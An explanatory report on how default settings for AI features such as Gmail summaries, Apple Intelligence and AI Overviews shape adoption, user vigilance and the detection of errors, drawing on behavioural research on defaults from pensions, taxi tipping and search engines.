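# Default-on and default-off AI features: how the starting setting affects adoption, user vigilance and the detection of failures

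## What a default is and what oversight means here

A *default* is the option that takes effect for people who do not actively select one (Beshears, Mason and Benartzi, 2022). An AI feature in a phone, email program or office suite either has a default setting or requires the user to choose whether to turn it on. The starting setting affects how many people use the feature and how carefully they check it, and both affect how soon people notice its mistakes.

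Three companies have released much the same feature, AI summaries of incoming messages, in three ways. The summary appears ahead of the messages themselves when the user opens a long email thread or picks up a phone after a few hours. On 10 November 2026, Google (2026) began extending such summaries in Gmail to all adults with work or school accounts. They are on from the start, and either the user or the organisation's administrator can disable them. This is *default-on*, or opt-out, meaning the feature runs unless someone switches it off. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) describes the app's summaries of unread chats as optional and off by default. This is *default-off*, or opt-in, meaning the feature stays off until someone switches it on.

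In a 2025 test version of the iPhone's software, Apple asked users during setup whether they wanted summaries of news alerts, according to Miller's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. The question covered three groups of apps (news and entertainment, communication and social, and everything else), according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. A *required choice* has no default, and the person must answer before going on. Economists call it an "active decision". *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) uses the term for a company's requirement that new employees state whether they wanted to join its pension plan.

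Few products fit these definitions perfectly. The iPhone screen that Gadget Hacks, a technology site, describes has one button for choosing notifications to summarize and another marked "Not Now". The user has to press one of them, but "Not Now" postpones the decision and leaves summaries off, just as default-off would. The company that Carroll and colleagues studied also had a fallback. It treated a missing form as a refusal to enrol, though it did not publicise this, and only about 5% of new employees failed to return the form. The researchers attributed the high compliance to the other papers in the packet, which the law required, and to reminders from the personnel department. A designer who wants a real required choice therefore needs to know what happens to people who don't answer, and how many of them there are.

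The same feature can also have different defaults for different groups of users. Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview* says that Gmail's summaries depend on a broader setting, "smart features", which is off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A user in Paris therefore has to turn that setting on to get the summaries that a user in Chicago gets without doing anything.

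Two similar arrangements are easy to mislabel. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) concerns website owners' refusals to let AI companies train on their pages. It compares a disclosed default, a question at sign-up and "no default", where the platform leaves the matter to owners, most of whom never act. In the sense used here, "no default" is still a default, since something happens to those who do nothing. A feature without an off switch has no default, because there is nothing to choose. *Imposing AI* (2025) gives the example of Strava, a sports-tracking app that introduced AI comments on users' activities with no way to turn them off.

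### Why people keep a default

Many people leave a setting as they found it, even when changing it takes a few seconds. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, and each leads to a different expectation about an AI feature.

Effort is the most obvious reason people keep a default. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) divides it into the physical work of responding and the mental work of finding out what one wants. Hiding Gmail's summary for good takes the physical kind, because a user has to turn off smart features in Google's office programs, which also removes other AI tools such as the side panel in Gmail. If effort is why people keep the summaries, then a simple, separate switch will change how many keep them, and some people who have them on do not like them.

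The mental effort of changing a default can be harder to remove. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, studied an Afghan phone company whose employees could change their savings rate by telling the personnel department in person or by phone, email or text message. The default still had a large effect. The only intervention that got employees to switch was a consultation that helped them work out a financial plan. Those most inclined to put off unpleasant tasks were also the most likely to keep the default, which suggests that people delay the decision because the effort comes now and the benefit comes later. For message summaries, a prominent switch may therefore prompt fewer users to change the setting than a sample summary of their own messages would, and a "Not Now" button makes it easy to postpone the decision.

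A default can also work as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and concluded that people stay with a default partly because it reveals what the policymaker favours. This is *implied endorsement*. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a successful replication of three of those experiments with 602 Americans. A Gmail user may reason that Google would not have switched summaries on for everybody unless they were good, and so have less reason to read the full thread. Implied endorsement therefore predicts wider use and less checking, at least among people who trust the company. People who suspect it of pushing a product could draw the opposite conclusion. Apple weakened any endorsement of its own when it attached a warning in red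 to news summaries: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." A default can also hold without endorsement, as it did for the Afghan employees, who knew that an open lottery had set their starting rates.

*Reference dependence* means that people count gains and losses from the default. Dinner and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home, fitted either cheap, inefficient light bulbs or expensive, efficient ones, and now offered to swap them for free. Participants wrote down their thoughts before choosing. They tended to list the installed bulb's merits earlier and to list more of them, and they chose the inefficient bulb more than twice as often when it was already in place. The researchers suggest that people search memory for one side of the case first, and that what they recall makes the other side harder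 to bring to mind. Someone who has always had message summaries would then think first of the time they save and see switching them off as a loss, while someone who has never had them would think first of the message they might misread. If the researchers are right, a developer who later reverses a default will meet resistance from people who would have been content with either setting at the start.

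The last reason is *inattention*, which means that the person does not know the setting exists or is not thinking about it. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) found that most of its participants had left Google's recording of their web and video history on, which was the default. It also cites research in which people given preset privacy settings understood their choices less well. That kind of recording happens out of sight, but a summary at the top of an email is visible, so people are more likely to overlook the setting that controls the summary than the summary itself. If inattention is the cause, a reminder should prompt a burst of switching. Text-message reminders in Afghanistan did not, and Blumenstock and colleagues attributed only a small role to inattention.

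These studies disagree on which reason matters most, and the answer can differ between settings. In the first light-bulb experiment, neither reported ease nor perceived endorsement predicted who kept the default, but the order and content of participants' thoughts did. However, those participants were describing their own motives in a hypothetical choice, while the Afghan employees had their salaries at stake and a harder calculation to make. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, by researchers who pooled 58 studies, suggests that defaults influence people more when they care less about the choice, as with search engines. Most users probably care little about message summaries, at least until one causes a problem.

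The reason people keep a default also affects what a designer should do. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, show that if people who keep a default are expressing a preference, the planner should pick the default that the fewest people will leave, but if they are making a mistake, the planner should induce them to choose for themselves. A similar problem arises in law. *Who sets the consent signal?* attributes 15% to 78% of website opt-outs from AI training to vendors' defaults, and it is legally unsettled whether such a default counts as the website owner's decision.

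### Four quantities that make up oversight

*Oversight* here means that users, developers and outsiders check an AI feature and can correct or stop it. The claim that a default strengthens or weakens oversight is too vague to test, so it helps to divide oversight into four measurable parts.

*Exposure* is the number of uses in which a feature's failures could occur. For message summaries, it is the number of summaries people read. A developer can limit exposure with a *staged rollout*, releasing the feature to a small share of users first and to more only if measurements stay acceptable. Google planned to release its summaries gradually over up to 15 days, which counts as a staged rollout only if bad measurements could halt it.

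*Vigilance* is the probability that a user notices a failure when one occurs. A garbled sentence in a summary is easy to notice, but if the summary changes "not before Friday" to "by Friday", the text still reads well and the user will find the error only by opening the thread.

The *reporting rate* is the share of failures that are both noticed and reported to someone who can act. Gmail places feedback icons below each summary so that users can report problems, and Apple added a way to report concerns about notification summaries. Developers also collect *telemetry*, the usage and error data that software sends back to them. Telemetry can reveal a crash without a user report, but it is much less useful for detecting a fluent summary that is false. WhatsApp's design hides messages and summaries from the company, so it cannot find errors by reading them and has to rely on users to report them.

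The fourth quantity is the developer's *time to respond*, from the arrival of a report to a correction or a halt. After the BBC and other news outlets complained about false headlines in Apple's news summaries, Apple said in early January 2025 that it was working on a fix. Ten days later, according to iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4*, Apple released a test version of the software with news summaries switched off. Ten days is a lower bound, because the complaints came before Apple's statement and a test version does not reach ordinary users. Some of the complaints came from publishers whose headlines the feature had rewritten, which shows that outsiders sometimes catch errors that readers miss.

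A default can push these quantities in opposite directions. The figures below are invented and describe a hypothetical email service with 100,000 users. Everyone with summaries turned on reads one a day, one summary in a thousand is wrong, and people report half of the errors they notice.

| | Default-off | Default-on |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (summaries read per day) | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Wrong summaries per day | 20 | 80 |
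| Vigilance | 50% | 20% |
| Errors noticed per day | 10 | 16 |
| Errors reported per day | 5 | 8 |
| Reporting rate | 25% | 10% |
| Errors nobody notices, per day | 10 | 64 |

In this example, default-on gives the developer more reports even though each user checks less well, because exposure rises by a larger factor than vigilance falls. It also leaves more than six times as many errors unnoticed, so each day of delay in responding does correspondingly more harm. The advantage in reports would reverse if vigilance under default-on were 10% instead of 20%. Users would then send only 4 reports a day, fewer than under default-off, despite four times the exposure.

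Checking takes other forms when a feature acts instead of displaying text. An AI *agent* carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending mail. It can pause at an *approval prompt*, a request for a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. In *automatic review*, a model checks each action instead of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A developer can ship either safeguard on or off, so the oversight itself can have a default.

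### Selection

The table leaves open why vigilance is lower under default-on. It is tempting to say that the default made people careless, but the same figures can arise when it has changed nobody's habits. Suppose that the 20,000 people who would switch summaries on for themselves always notice half of the errors, whatever the starting setting, and that the 60,000 who have summaries only because of the default notice one in ten. Average vigilance across the 80,000 is then

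(20,000 × 50% + 60,000 × 10%) / 80,000 = 20%.

The whole fall from 50% to 20% comes from *selection*, the difference between people who choose a setting and people who are given it. Comparing users who opted in with users whom a company opted in mixes selection with any effect the default itself has on behaviour. That comparison may be good enough for predicting future error reports, but it can't show whether changing the default would make the same person check less.

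The Afghan savings data show how misleading such a comparison can be. The company started some employees at a savings rate of 5% of salary and the rest at zero. Most of those who opted in from zero went to the maximum of 10%, and only 6 of 472 actively chose 5%. Default enrolment greatly increased the number of employees who saved, but anyone who looked only at the savers would see higher rates among those who had opted in and might conclude that default-off promotes saving. Blumenstock and colleagues avoided this error because they had assigned the starting rates at random and could compare everyone in each group, including people who had switched. Carroll and colleagues had no random assignment, so they compared employees hired before and after a change in procedure. They removed recent hires who had left early, because people who expect to stay at a company have more reason to join its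 pension plan.

Users who opt out are also self-selected. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis warns that the people who opt out of a protective default may be those who would benefit most from it. AI summaries raise a slightly different worry. The users who switch them off may be the ones who caught a bad error, which would leave users who are, on average, less likely to catch the next one.

The first step is to list which AI features are already on, for whom and by whose decision, and then to estimate how many people will have each one on and how closely they will check its output or actions. Those estimates can be used to calculate how soon failures will be detected. The next step is to set up feedback channels and a staged rollout, and the last is to decide whether each feature should start on, start off or require users to choose.

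## Listing what is switched on, for whom and by whose decision

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, has no single off switch. In *How to remove AI from your life*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?, Morgan gives one procedure for uninstalling the Copilot app from Windows and another for disabling Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Users have to repeat the Office procedure in each program and on each device. Someone who says Copilot is off may have removed only the Windows app and still have the assistant in Excel.

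A list of AI features is more useful if it breaks "on" into separate questions. The table covers six of these questions for Apple Intelligence, the AI features built into Apple's phones and computers, and AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results.

| Question | Apple Intelligence on a Mac, early 2025 | AI Overviews, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it present without the user choosing it? | Yes, from macOS 15.3 | Yes, in the countries and languages Google covers |
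| Does it run unasked? | Partly: summaries do, image tools wait for a request | Yes, on searches that Google's systems select |
| Can it act without approval? | Not in the case of summaries, which only display text | No, it only displays text |
| Does the user's data go to the developer? | Needs a separate check; some models run on the device | Yes, Google uses searches and feedback to develop its AI |
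| Can the user remove it? | Yes, in the settings | No, but a filter hides it for one search at a time |
| Can an update undo the user's choice? | Some users reported that one did | There is no lasting choice to undo |

How often users are exposed to a feature's failures depends heavily on whether it runs without being asked. A summary can go wrong every time a message arrives, while an image generator can be on for a million people and produce no failures if none of them opens it. Agreeing once can also start a feature that then runs continuously. Recall, a Windows feature that saves snapshots of what the user has been doing, stays off unless the user turns it on when setting up the computer, but Morgan warns that it is easy to agree without realising what it does.

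The question about approval matters little for either product in the table. It matters most for agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose permission settings determine which actions need a person's consent.

### Apple's change of default

When Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in October 2024, users had to turn it on themselves, according to the technology site TechSpot. Apple released macOS 15.3 on 27 January 2025. It was the first version of the Mac's operating system to turn the features on by default, according to Penn ISC, the University of Pennsylvania's computing department. The iPhone and iPad updates made the same change. TidBITS's *Apple Intelligence to Be Enabled on All Compatible Devices* (2025) quotes Apple's developer notes, according to which the Mac would turn the features on during "onboarding", the setup steps after an installation or upgrade, and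 anyone who did not want them would have to turn them off in the settings. Apple was still calling the whole set a beta, or test version.

TechSpot thought slow adoption was the likely reason for the change but offered no evidence. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 18.3 turns on Apple Intelligence by default* pointed out that the wording of Apple's notes made it hard to tell whether people would get to decide during setup. That determines whether the feature is default-on or a required choice, and the surest way to find out is to go through the setup on a real device.

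Because of the false headlines, the same updates suspended Apple Intelligence's summaries for all news and entertainment apps. An iPhone owner who installed the update and changed no settings could therefore go from having no Apple Intelligence to having all of it except those summaries. An entry reading "Apple Intelligence: on" would not have shown that Apple had turned off the one component it judged too unreliable to leave running.

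Two weeks later, some people who had turned Apple Intelligence off found it on again. The blog post *macOS 15.3.1* (2025) collects their complaints, including one from Ric Ford, who noticed the change after installing the 15.3.1 update. A handful of complaints can't show how often this happened or whether Apple intended it. But the update contained security fixes that Apple recommended for everyone, so users who wanted to be sure of keeping Apple Intelligence off would have had to go without those fixes.

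With automatic updates, users don't even get a moment to consider whether they want a new feature on. *How to wipe AI from your life* (Schulz, 2026) describes a woman whose iPhone updated itself overnight in November 2026 and who then found bad summaries at the top of her text message chats.

Help pages are a less reliable guide to starting settings than checking a device. UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026), which the university last verified in August, describes the features as opt-in, which conflicts with Apple's notes from the year before. Apple may have changed the setup since, or the university may have meant only that users can switch the features on and off. The page is more useful for explaining that turning Apple Intelligence off also deletes the AI models from the device's storage. To establish the starting setting, whoever compiles the list should check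 one new device and one freshly updated device, and record which features are on, the version number and the date. Testing an update on a device where someone has already turned the feature off will show whether it stays off.

### A feature without a switch

Google says in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that AI Overviews are a core part of its search engine, like the fact boxes it calls knowledge panels, and that users cannot turn them off. Raicu quoted the same wording in August 2025 in *From “Surprise and Delight” to “Startle and Dismay”*, so this is a settled position. Users who want plain links can select a "Web" filter, but only after searching, and Raicu notes that they may have to open a "More" menu to find it.

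During testing, people could opt in to early versions of AI Overviews through Search Labs, Google's programme for trying out experiments. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* reproduces Google's explanation of why users can't turn the feature off, which begins with how extensively the company had tested it in Labs. That testing is weak support for removing the choice, because the testers were volunteers and their experience may not match everyone else's.

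Without an off switch, Google also can't see a rise in the number of people turning overviews off, which can warn a developer that something is wrong. It still has the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each overview, but these help only if people bother to press them.

Whether an overview appears is separate from whether Google may learn from the search. Google uses people's searches and feedback to develop its AI, and at the end of November 2026 it was introducing a new control over part of this. *You can soon block Google's AI from training on your Search history* (Bonggolto, 2026) described the control as still to come. A day later, *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google had added it. Both headlines refer to search history, but the label Schwartz quotes covers only "saved media", so the setting may be narrower than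 the headlines suggest. Someone who unticks it will still see overviews.

### Vendor, administrator and user

Up to three parties decide whether a feature is on. The vendor chooses which settings exist and what their defaults are. In a school or company, an administrator can then set many of them for everyone, and users control the rest. Users see only the result, so they can easily credit or blame the wrong party.

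*As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a change of default in American schools in the second half of 2026. In August Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who use Google Classroom, its system for managing lessons. In September New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, announced one-year moratoriums on pupils' use of generative AI. In early November Google said it would reverse the default over the coming months by turning off Gemini and all search tools for schools, and administrators would have to turn on each one they wanted.

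Many administrators wanted search without AI, but they did not get that option. Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, said that pupils in schools that ban AI would lose access to search and would "see a message from their school that indicates it's not available." The school would have banned AI, but Google had tied search to AI, and a pupil reading the message would have no way of knowing that. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI features and keep search.

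Between a committee meeting on Friday 13 November and the following Monday, AI Overviews disappeared from the devices that the Los Angeles school district issues to pupils, probably because the district had blocked them with another company's tool. The district made no announcement. Parents worked out what had happened by filming their children's screens, and the district confirmed it when activists asked. Google says nobody can turn the feature off, but it was off for pupils in a district of half a million, and neither Google's help page nor the screen would have shown them who had turned it off.

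The same confusion can arise in an office. Morgan warns that people who sign in to Microsoft's programs with a work or school account may not see the option to disable Copilot. Microsoft may not offer the option for those accounts, or the employer may have withheld it. After Apple changed its default, Penn ISC suggested that administrators of university-owned Macs consider restricting Apple Intelligence through management software. An employee with a restricted Mac could easily conclude that Apple ships the features off. If people read a default as advice, as the organ-donation and pension experiments suggest, this employee would think the caution came from Apple rather than the university.

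Administrators also affect what users see when they leave a setting untouched. Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, a page for administrators, explains that in regions where these features are off by default, if the administrator has set no value, Gmail asks each user to choose in a pop-up window. For each feature, the list therefore needs the vendor's setting, the administrator's setting (including "none") and what the user can still change. Comparing a managed account with a personal one on the same version of the software will often distinguish the vendor's setting from the administrator's.

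The type of account can matter as much as the administrator. Until 2025, Anthropic trained its models on consumers' conversations with its chatbot Claude only if those users had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that under the new policy the company may use the conversations unless the user disables the setting, and may still process some content even then. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the change as giving users a choice. Both descriptions are accurate, since users can turn the setting off, but readers learn only from Wheeler's what happens if they do nothing.

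The new default covers the Free, Pro and Max plans. It does not cover Claude for Work, Claude for Education or companies that build on Anthropic's models through its programming interface. Anthropic says that on a Claude for Work account, the customer (usually the employer) is the "controller" of the data and instructs Anthropic how it may be used. Two programmers at the same company can therefore use the same version of Claude Code under different rules if one signs in with a personal Pro account and the other with the company's. This also affects whose conversations Anthropic can learn from. A business account is not more private in every respect, because the employer can read and export its employees' conversation history. A list that records only whether data goes to the developer will omit the employer's access, which may matter more to the employee.

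### Interfaces that push a feature

A feature that is off or idle can still be hard to avoid. *Imposing AI* catalogues ways that software companies steer people towards AI features. Over four months from September 2024, three researchers in human-computer interaction collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI-related changes in 53 pieces of software. The examples came from programs they used themselves, from colleagues, friends and family, and from open calls on the social network Mastodon. The researchers included only features labelled as AI, in products that had previously existed without generative AI. They sorted the examples into groups, tagged each one ("takes up space", "unremovable"), and compared the results with an existing classification of deceptive designs.

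The researchers describe two broad strategies. Companies give AI features the best places on the screen at the expense of older functions, and they present AI as magic or as a helpful assistant, which draws attention away from its weaknesses. Several examples in the first group bear directly on the checklist:

- In Notion, a note-taking program, pressing the space bar can open the AI assistant, while other commands need a slash. People who hit the space bar by accident may then appear in the usage figures.
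- New Notion databases come with an AI summary field. Users can delete every other kind of field, but this one they can only "ignore".
- YouTube began dubbing videos automatically. The researchers found a way to turn this off for each video but none to turn it off altogether.
- On X, refusing to let the company train AI on one's data took five steps, and the researchers contrast such hidden settings with the prominence of the AI features themselves.

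The examples show that these designs exist in widely used products, but not how common they are. The researchers give no counts or percentages because, they say, their collection reflects the mostly American software they use every day. Some examples were out of date by the time the researchers submitted the paper. They did not study how users responded, so the catalogue has no estimate of how much a prominent button raises use. They also did not investigate what the companies intended. The collection probably favours conspicuous features, because people send in what they have noticed.

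In the catalogue, the researchers also class default-on AI as a "bad default", a setting against the user's interests, partly because they count AI's environmental impact as a harm to everyone. Someone who finds the summaries useful and gives less weight to that impact would classify the same setting differently. The finding that a button is large, or that a field cannot be deleted, does not depend on that judgement. The list need only record how a feature can start by accident, how many steps it takes to refuse it, and whether the refusal is permanent or only "maybe later".

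### What European law fixes in advance

European Union law limits which starting settings companies can choose. Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires data protection by default, which means that an organisation may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose unless the person changes the setting. The rule covers how much data the organisation collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them. In particular, the default must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people.

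Article 25(2) regulates data processing and does not forbid default-on AI features as such. Its effect depends largely on how the purpose is described. If the purpose is to summarise an email thread, then processing the thread is necessary, and the remaining question is whether the company had a lawful basis for summarising it unasked. Training a model on the same thread is a different purpose and needs its own justification. Article 25(2) therefore mainly affects where the data goes, and has very little bearing on whether a button is on the screen or a user can remove it.

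The duty falls on the controller. For a consumer account, that is normally the company offering the service, but Anthropic says that for Claude for Work it is the customer. So an employer that leaves a vendor's settings unchanged may be answerable for a default it never consciously chose.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing vigilance. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't prescribe a starting setting, and enabling people to stay aware of over-reliance is a weaker requirement than showing that they catch errors. It also applies only to high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, education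 or credit scoring, so it doesn't cover an ordinary email summary.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone relying on Article 14 would need to check which date now applies to their system.

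Gmail's summaries are off by default in Europe and on by default in most other places. *How to Turn Off AI in Gmail* (Zacks, 2026) reports the same split for the AI writing and search tools that Google began adding in January 2026. The split does not prove that Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires this default, because the features are also off by default in Britain, which has kept its own version of the regulation, and in Switzerland and Japan, which have separate data-protection laws. Google may be complying with several laws, or being cautious wherever it expects regulators to object.

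An account's settings may also differ from the stated default. Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, found smart features turned on in one of his accounts, although Google says they are off by default in the European Union. One account is weak evidence, and he may have agreed to a pop-up years earlier, before the setting covered Gemini. If so, the list should also record what each feature's setting controlled when the user agreed to it.

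## Estimating how many people will have the feature on

The best-known measurement of how a default affects take-up comes from a pension plan. A large American company switched from having new employees sign up to enrolling them unless they objected. In 2001 Madrian and Shea reported that 37% of employees took part under the old rule and 86% under the new one, 3 to 15 months after joining the company. Beshears, Choi and colleagues review this and later studies in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (2024). At other large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points six months after hiring, but by only 31 to 34 points after three years, as more employees under the opt-in rule signed up. At the company that Carroll and colleagues studied, participation after three months was 28 points higher when employees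 were required to choose than under opt-in, and opt-in took two and a half years to catch up. A forecast for a default-off feature therefore needs a date, because a figure from the first month will be too low for the third year.

Most defaults have smaller effects than this. The researchers mentioned earlier who pooled 58 studies, with 73,675 participants, found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common conversion turns a d of 0.68 into odds about 3.4 times as high, compared with about ten times as high in Madrian and Shea's company. At the average effect, if 30% of users would switch a feature on themselves, default-on would raise the share to about 60%. If only 2% would, it would raise the share to about 6.5%.

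The average is a poor guide to any single case because the 58 results varied widely. Most showed an effect in the expected direction, several showed no significant effect, and two showed the reverse. Defaults had more influence on consumer choices and less on environmental ones. They also had more influence when people took the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. An AI feature in a consumer app could meet all three conditions for a stronger effect, so there is reason to expect an above-average one, but the researchers could explain only part of the variation.

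### Why the savings estimate shrank

The purpose of a pension plan is to get people to save, and participation is only a step towards that. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. When they extrapolated from employees' first year, as the early research suggested, they estimated that savings rose by an average of 2.6% of income, but their full calculation gave 0.6%.

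At the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the estimate fell in three steps:

| What the calculation includes | Rise in savings rate (percentage points of income) |
|---|---|
| First year of employment only | 2.2 |
| First five years | 1.8 |
| Employer contributions lost by people who left early | 1.5 |
| Withdrawals by people leaving the firm | 0.6 |

The first drop occurred because employees who had to sign up gradually caught up. The largest drop came from withdrawals. Across the study, people cashed out 42% of their balances when they left an employer.

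Automatic yearly contribution increases were also less popular than the 85% or so acceptance estimated in earlier research. For most plans in that research, the data showed only who had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions actually went up, and found that at 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. These firms may be unusual, since Vanguard, a large plan administrator, has reported acceptance of 60% or more. When the researchers used Vanguard's rates instead, the effects were still far smaller than the early estimates.

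The jump from 37% to 86% is still correct, because Madrian and Shea counted participants accurately. The later research changed the estimate of how much participation adds to savings. A developer can make the same mistake by correctly predicting how many people will have an AI feature on and then treating them all as users. The gap between having an AI feature and using it may be even wider, because people have to act to withdraw a pension but can ignore a summary without doing anything. Replacing a phone or opening a new account is like changing jobs, in that people start again from the default unless their settings carry over. And if an update turns on another AI feature, people may object to the addition, so their acceptance of earlier features is weak evidence that they will accept the new one.

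### When leaving a default is worth the trouble

Payment screens in New York taxis offer preset tips, and passengers who want to give a different amount must enter it themselves. Donkor (2026) modelled 8.6 million of these decisions in *Defaults and Decisions* and its online appendix. The model's two costs are the *deviation cost*, which is the discomfort of tipping less than one thinks right, and the *opt-out cost*, which is the effort of entering a different tip.

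For a fare F, a preset tip rate d and a passenger whose ideal rate is T, accepting the preset costs

F × d + (θ/2) × (T − d)²,

where the second term applies only if the preset is below the ideal. The number θ sets how much a shortfall bothers people, and Donkor estimates it at 749. The passenger compares this cost with that of the best custom tip and enters the custom tip only if the saving is greater than the opt-out cost. Opt-out costs vary from person to person, with an estimated average of about 68 cents. The probability of leaving the presets is

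1 − e^(−1.462 × saving in dollars).

Suppose a passenger thinks 18% is right and sees presets of 20%, 25% and 30%. On a $15 fare, the 20% preset costs $3.00. The model's best custom tip is 16%, which costs $2.55 including the discomfort of tipping below 18%. The saving is 45 cents, and the model gives the passenger a 48% chance of entering a custom tip. On a $30 fare, the saving is $1.20 and the chance rises to 83%. *The Economic Value of Norm Conformity and Menu Opt Out Costs* (Donkor, 2023), an earlier version of the study, explains that the opt-out cost can be estimated from this difference between fares. Because the presets are percentages, accepting one costs more as the fare rises, while entering another tip takes the same effort. The share of passengers who enter their own tip at each fare therefore shows how much that effort bothers them.

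Donkor attributes 84% of people's adherence to the presets to the interaction between the effort of entering a tip and the discomfort of tipping too little. If entering a tip took no effort, nearly everyone whose preferred tip was not on the menu would enter it. If tipping too little caused no discomfort, passengers would have little reason to tip. On the $15 fare, they would save $3 by entering zero, and by the appendix's formula about 99% would do so.

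The 84% figure does not carry over to an AI feature. Switching off email summaries saves no money, so a user who hardly minds them has little reason to act, and even a small effort is enough to keep them on. In both cases, though, whether people switch depends on how much worse off the wrong setting leaves them, compared with the effort of changing it. An easier switch should therefore mainly affect people who dislike the feature, and more people should leave a default that suits fewer of them. The taxi data support the second prediction. In 2010, two payment companies offered different tip presets at the same time. On fares of at least $15, 38% of passengers chose none of the presets when they were 15%, 20% and 25%, compared with 50% when they were 20%, 25% and 30%. For most people Donkor surveyed, the ideal tip was below the higher menu's presets or near its lowest one.

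The estimate of the deviation cost depends heavily on how the ideal tip is defined. Donkor defined it in two ways, by asking people what was appropriate and by paying them to guess the average answer. The average replies were close, at 17.6% and 18.4%, but the estimate of θ was 43,665 with the first and 749 with the second. The opt-out cost hardly changed. A developer who borrows from this model can therefore trust its estimate of the effort of opting out more than its estimate of how much people mind a poor match, and would have to measure the latter among their own users.

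### Search engines and forgotten settings

Unlike a taxi passenger, who has to look at the screen, people can go for years without thinking about their browser's search engine. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this default with US computer users, 1,461 of whom completed it. The researchers asked one randomly chosen group which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group chose Microsoft's Bing.

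The researchers offered another group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. The researchers then left them alone. Among those who accepted, Bing's share fell to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. If those who refused stayed with Google, about 37% of the whole group was still on Bing after two months, compared with the 1.2% who picked it when asked.

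Of the people who stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. The researchers estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive and that the effort of switching is negligible for the rest. In the taxi model, by contrast, effort matters a great deal, and in the Afghan savings study inattention played only a small role. An obvious explanation for the difference from the taxi study is that passengers see the presets on every ride. For an AI feature, it matters whether the setting appears on screen with the feature or sits in a menu that people rarely open.

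Trying Bing also changed some people's minds. The researchers paid another group to use it for two weeks and then asked them to choose between Bing and Google. A third of the Google users who had accepted $10 kept Bing. A required choice at setup therefore reflects what people expect of a feature they have not tried, and some who decline would have liked it. In the researchers' simulations, a choice screen at installation raised Bing's market share by 1.3 percentage points, and making Bing the default everywhere raised it by 39 points. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later cut Google's share by 15 points.

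The participants were paid survey-takers, and the choice-screen and two-day-offer groups each had fewer than 150 Google users. They had also changed the default themselves, following instructions, so they knew it had changed. If a company changes a default silently, fewer people may know there is anything to change back.

### Wording and layout

Two screens with the same default can produce very different numbers. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 internet users whether they would accept notices about further health surveys. With an empty box marked "Notify me about more health surveys", 48.2% agreed. With an empty box marked "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", 96.3% did. People often treat this contrast as the effect of a default, but the wording changed along with it. The researchers also tested both sentences with the box already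 ticked, so the default can be separated from the wording:

| Wording | Default: no notices | Default: notices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | 48.2% | 73.8% | 25.6 points |
| "Do NOT notify me" | 69.2% | 96.3% | 27.1 points |

The default alone accounts for about half of the famous gap.

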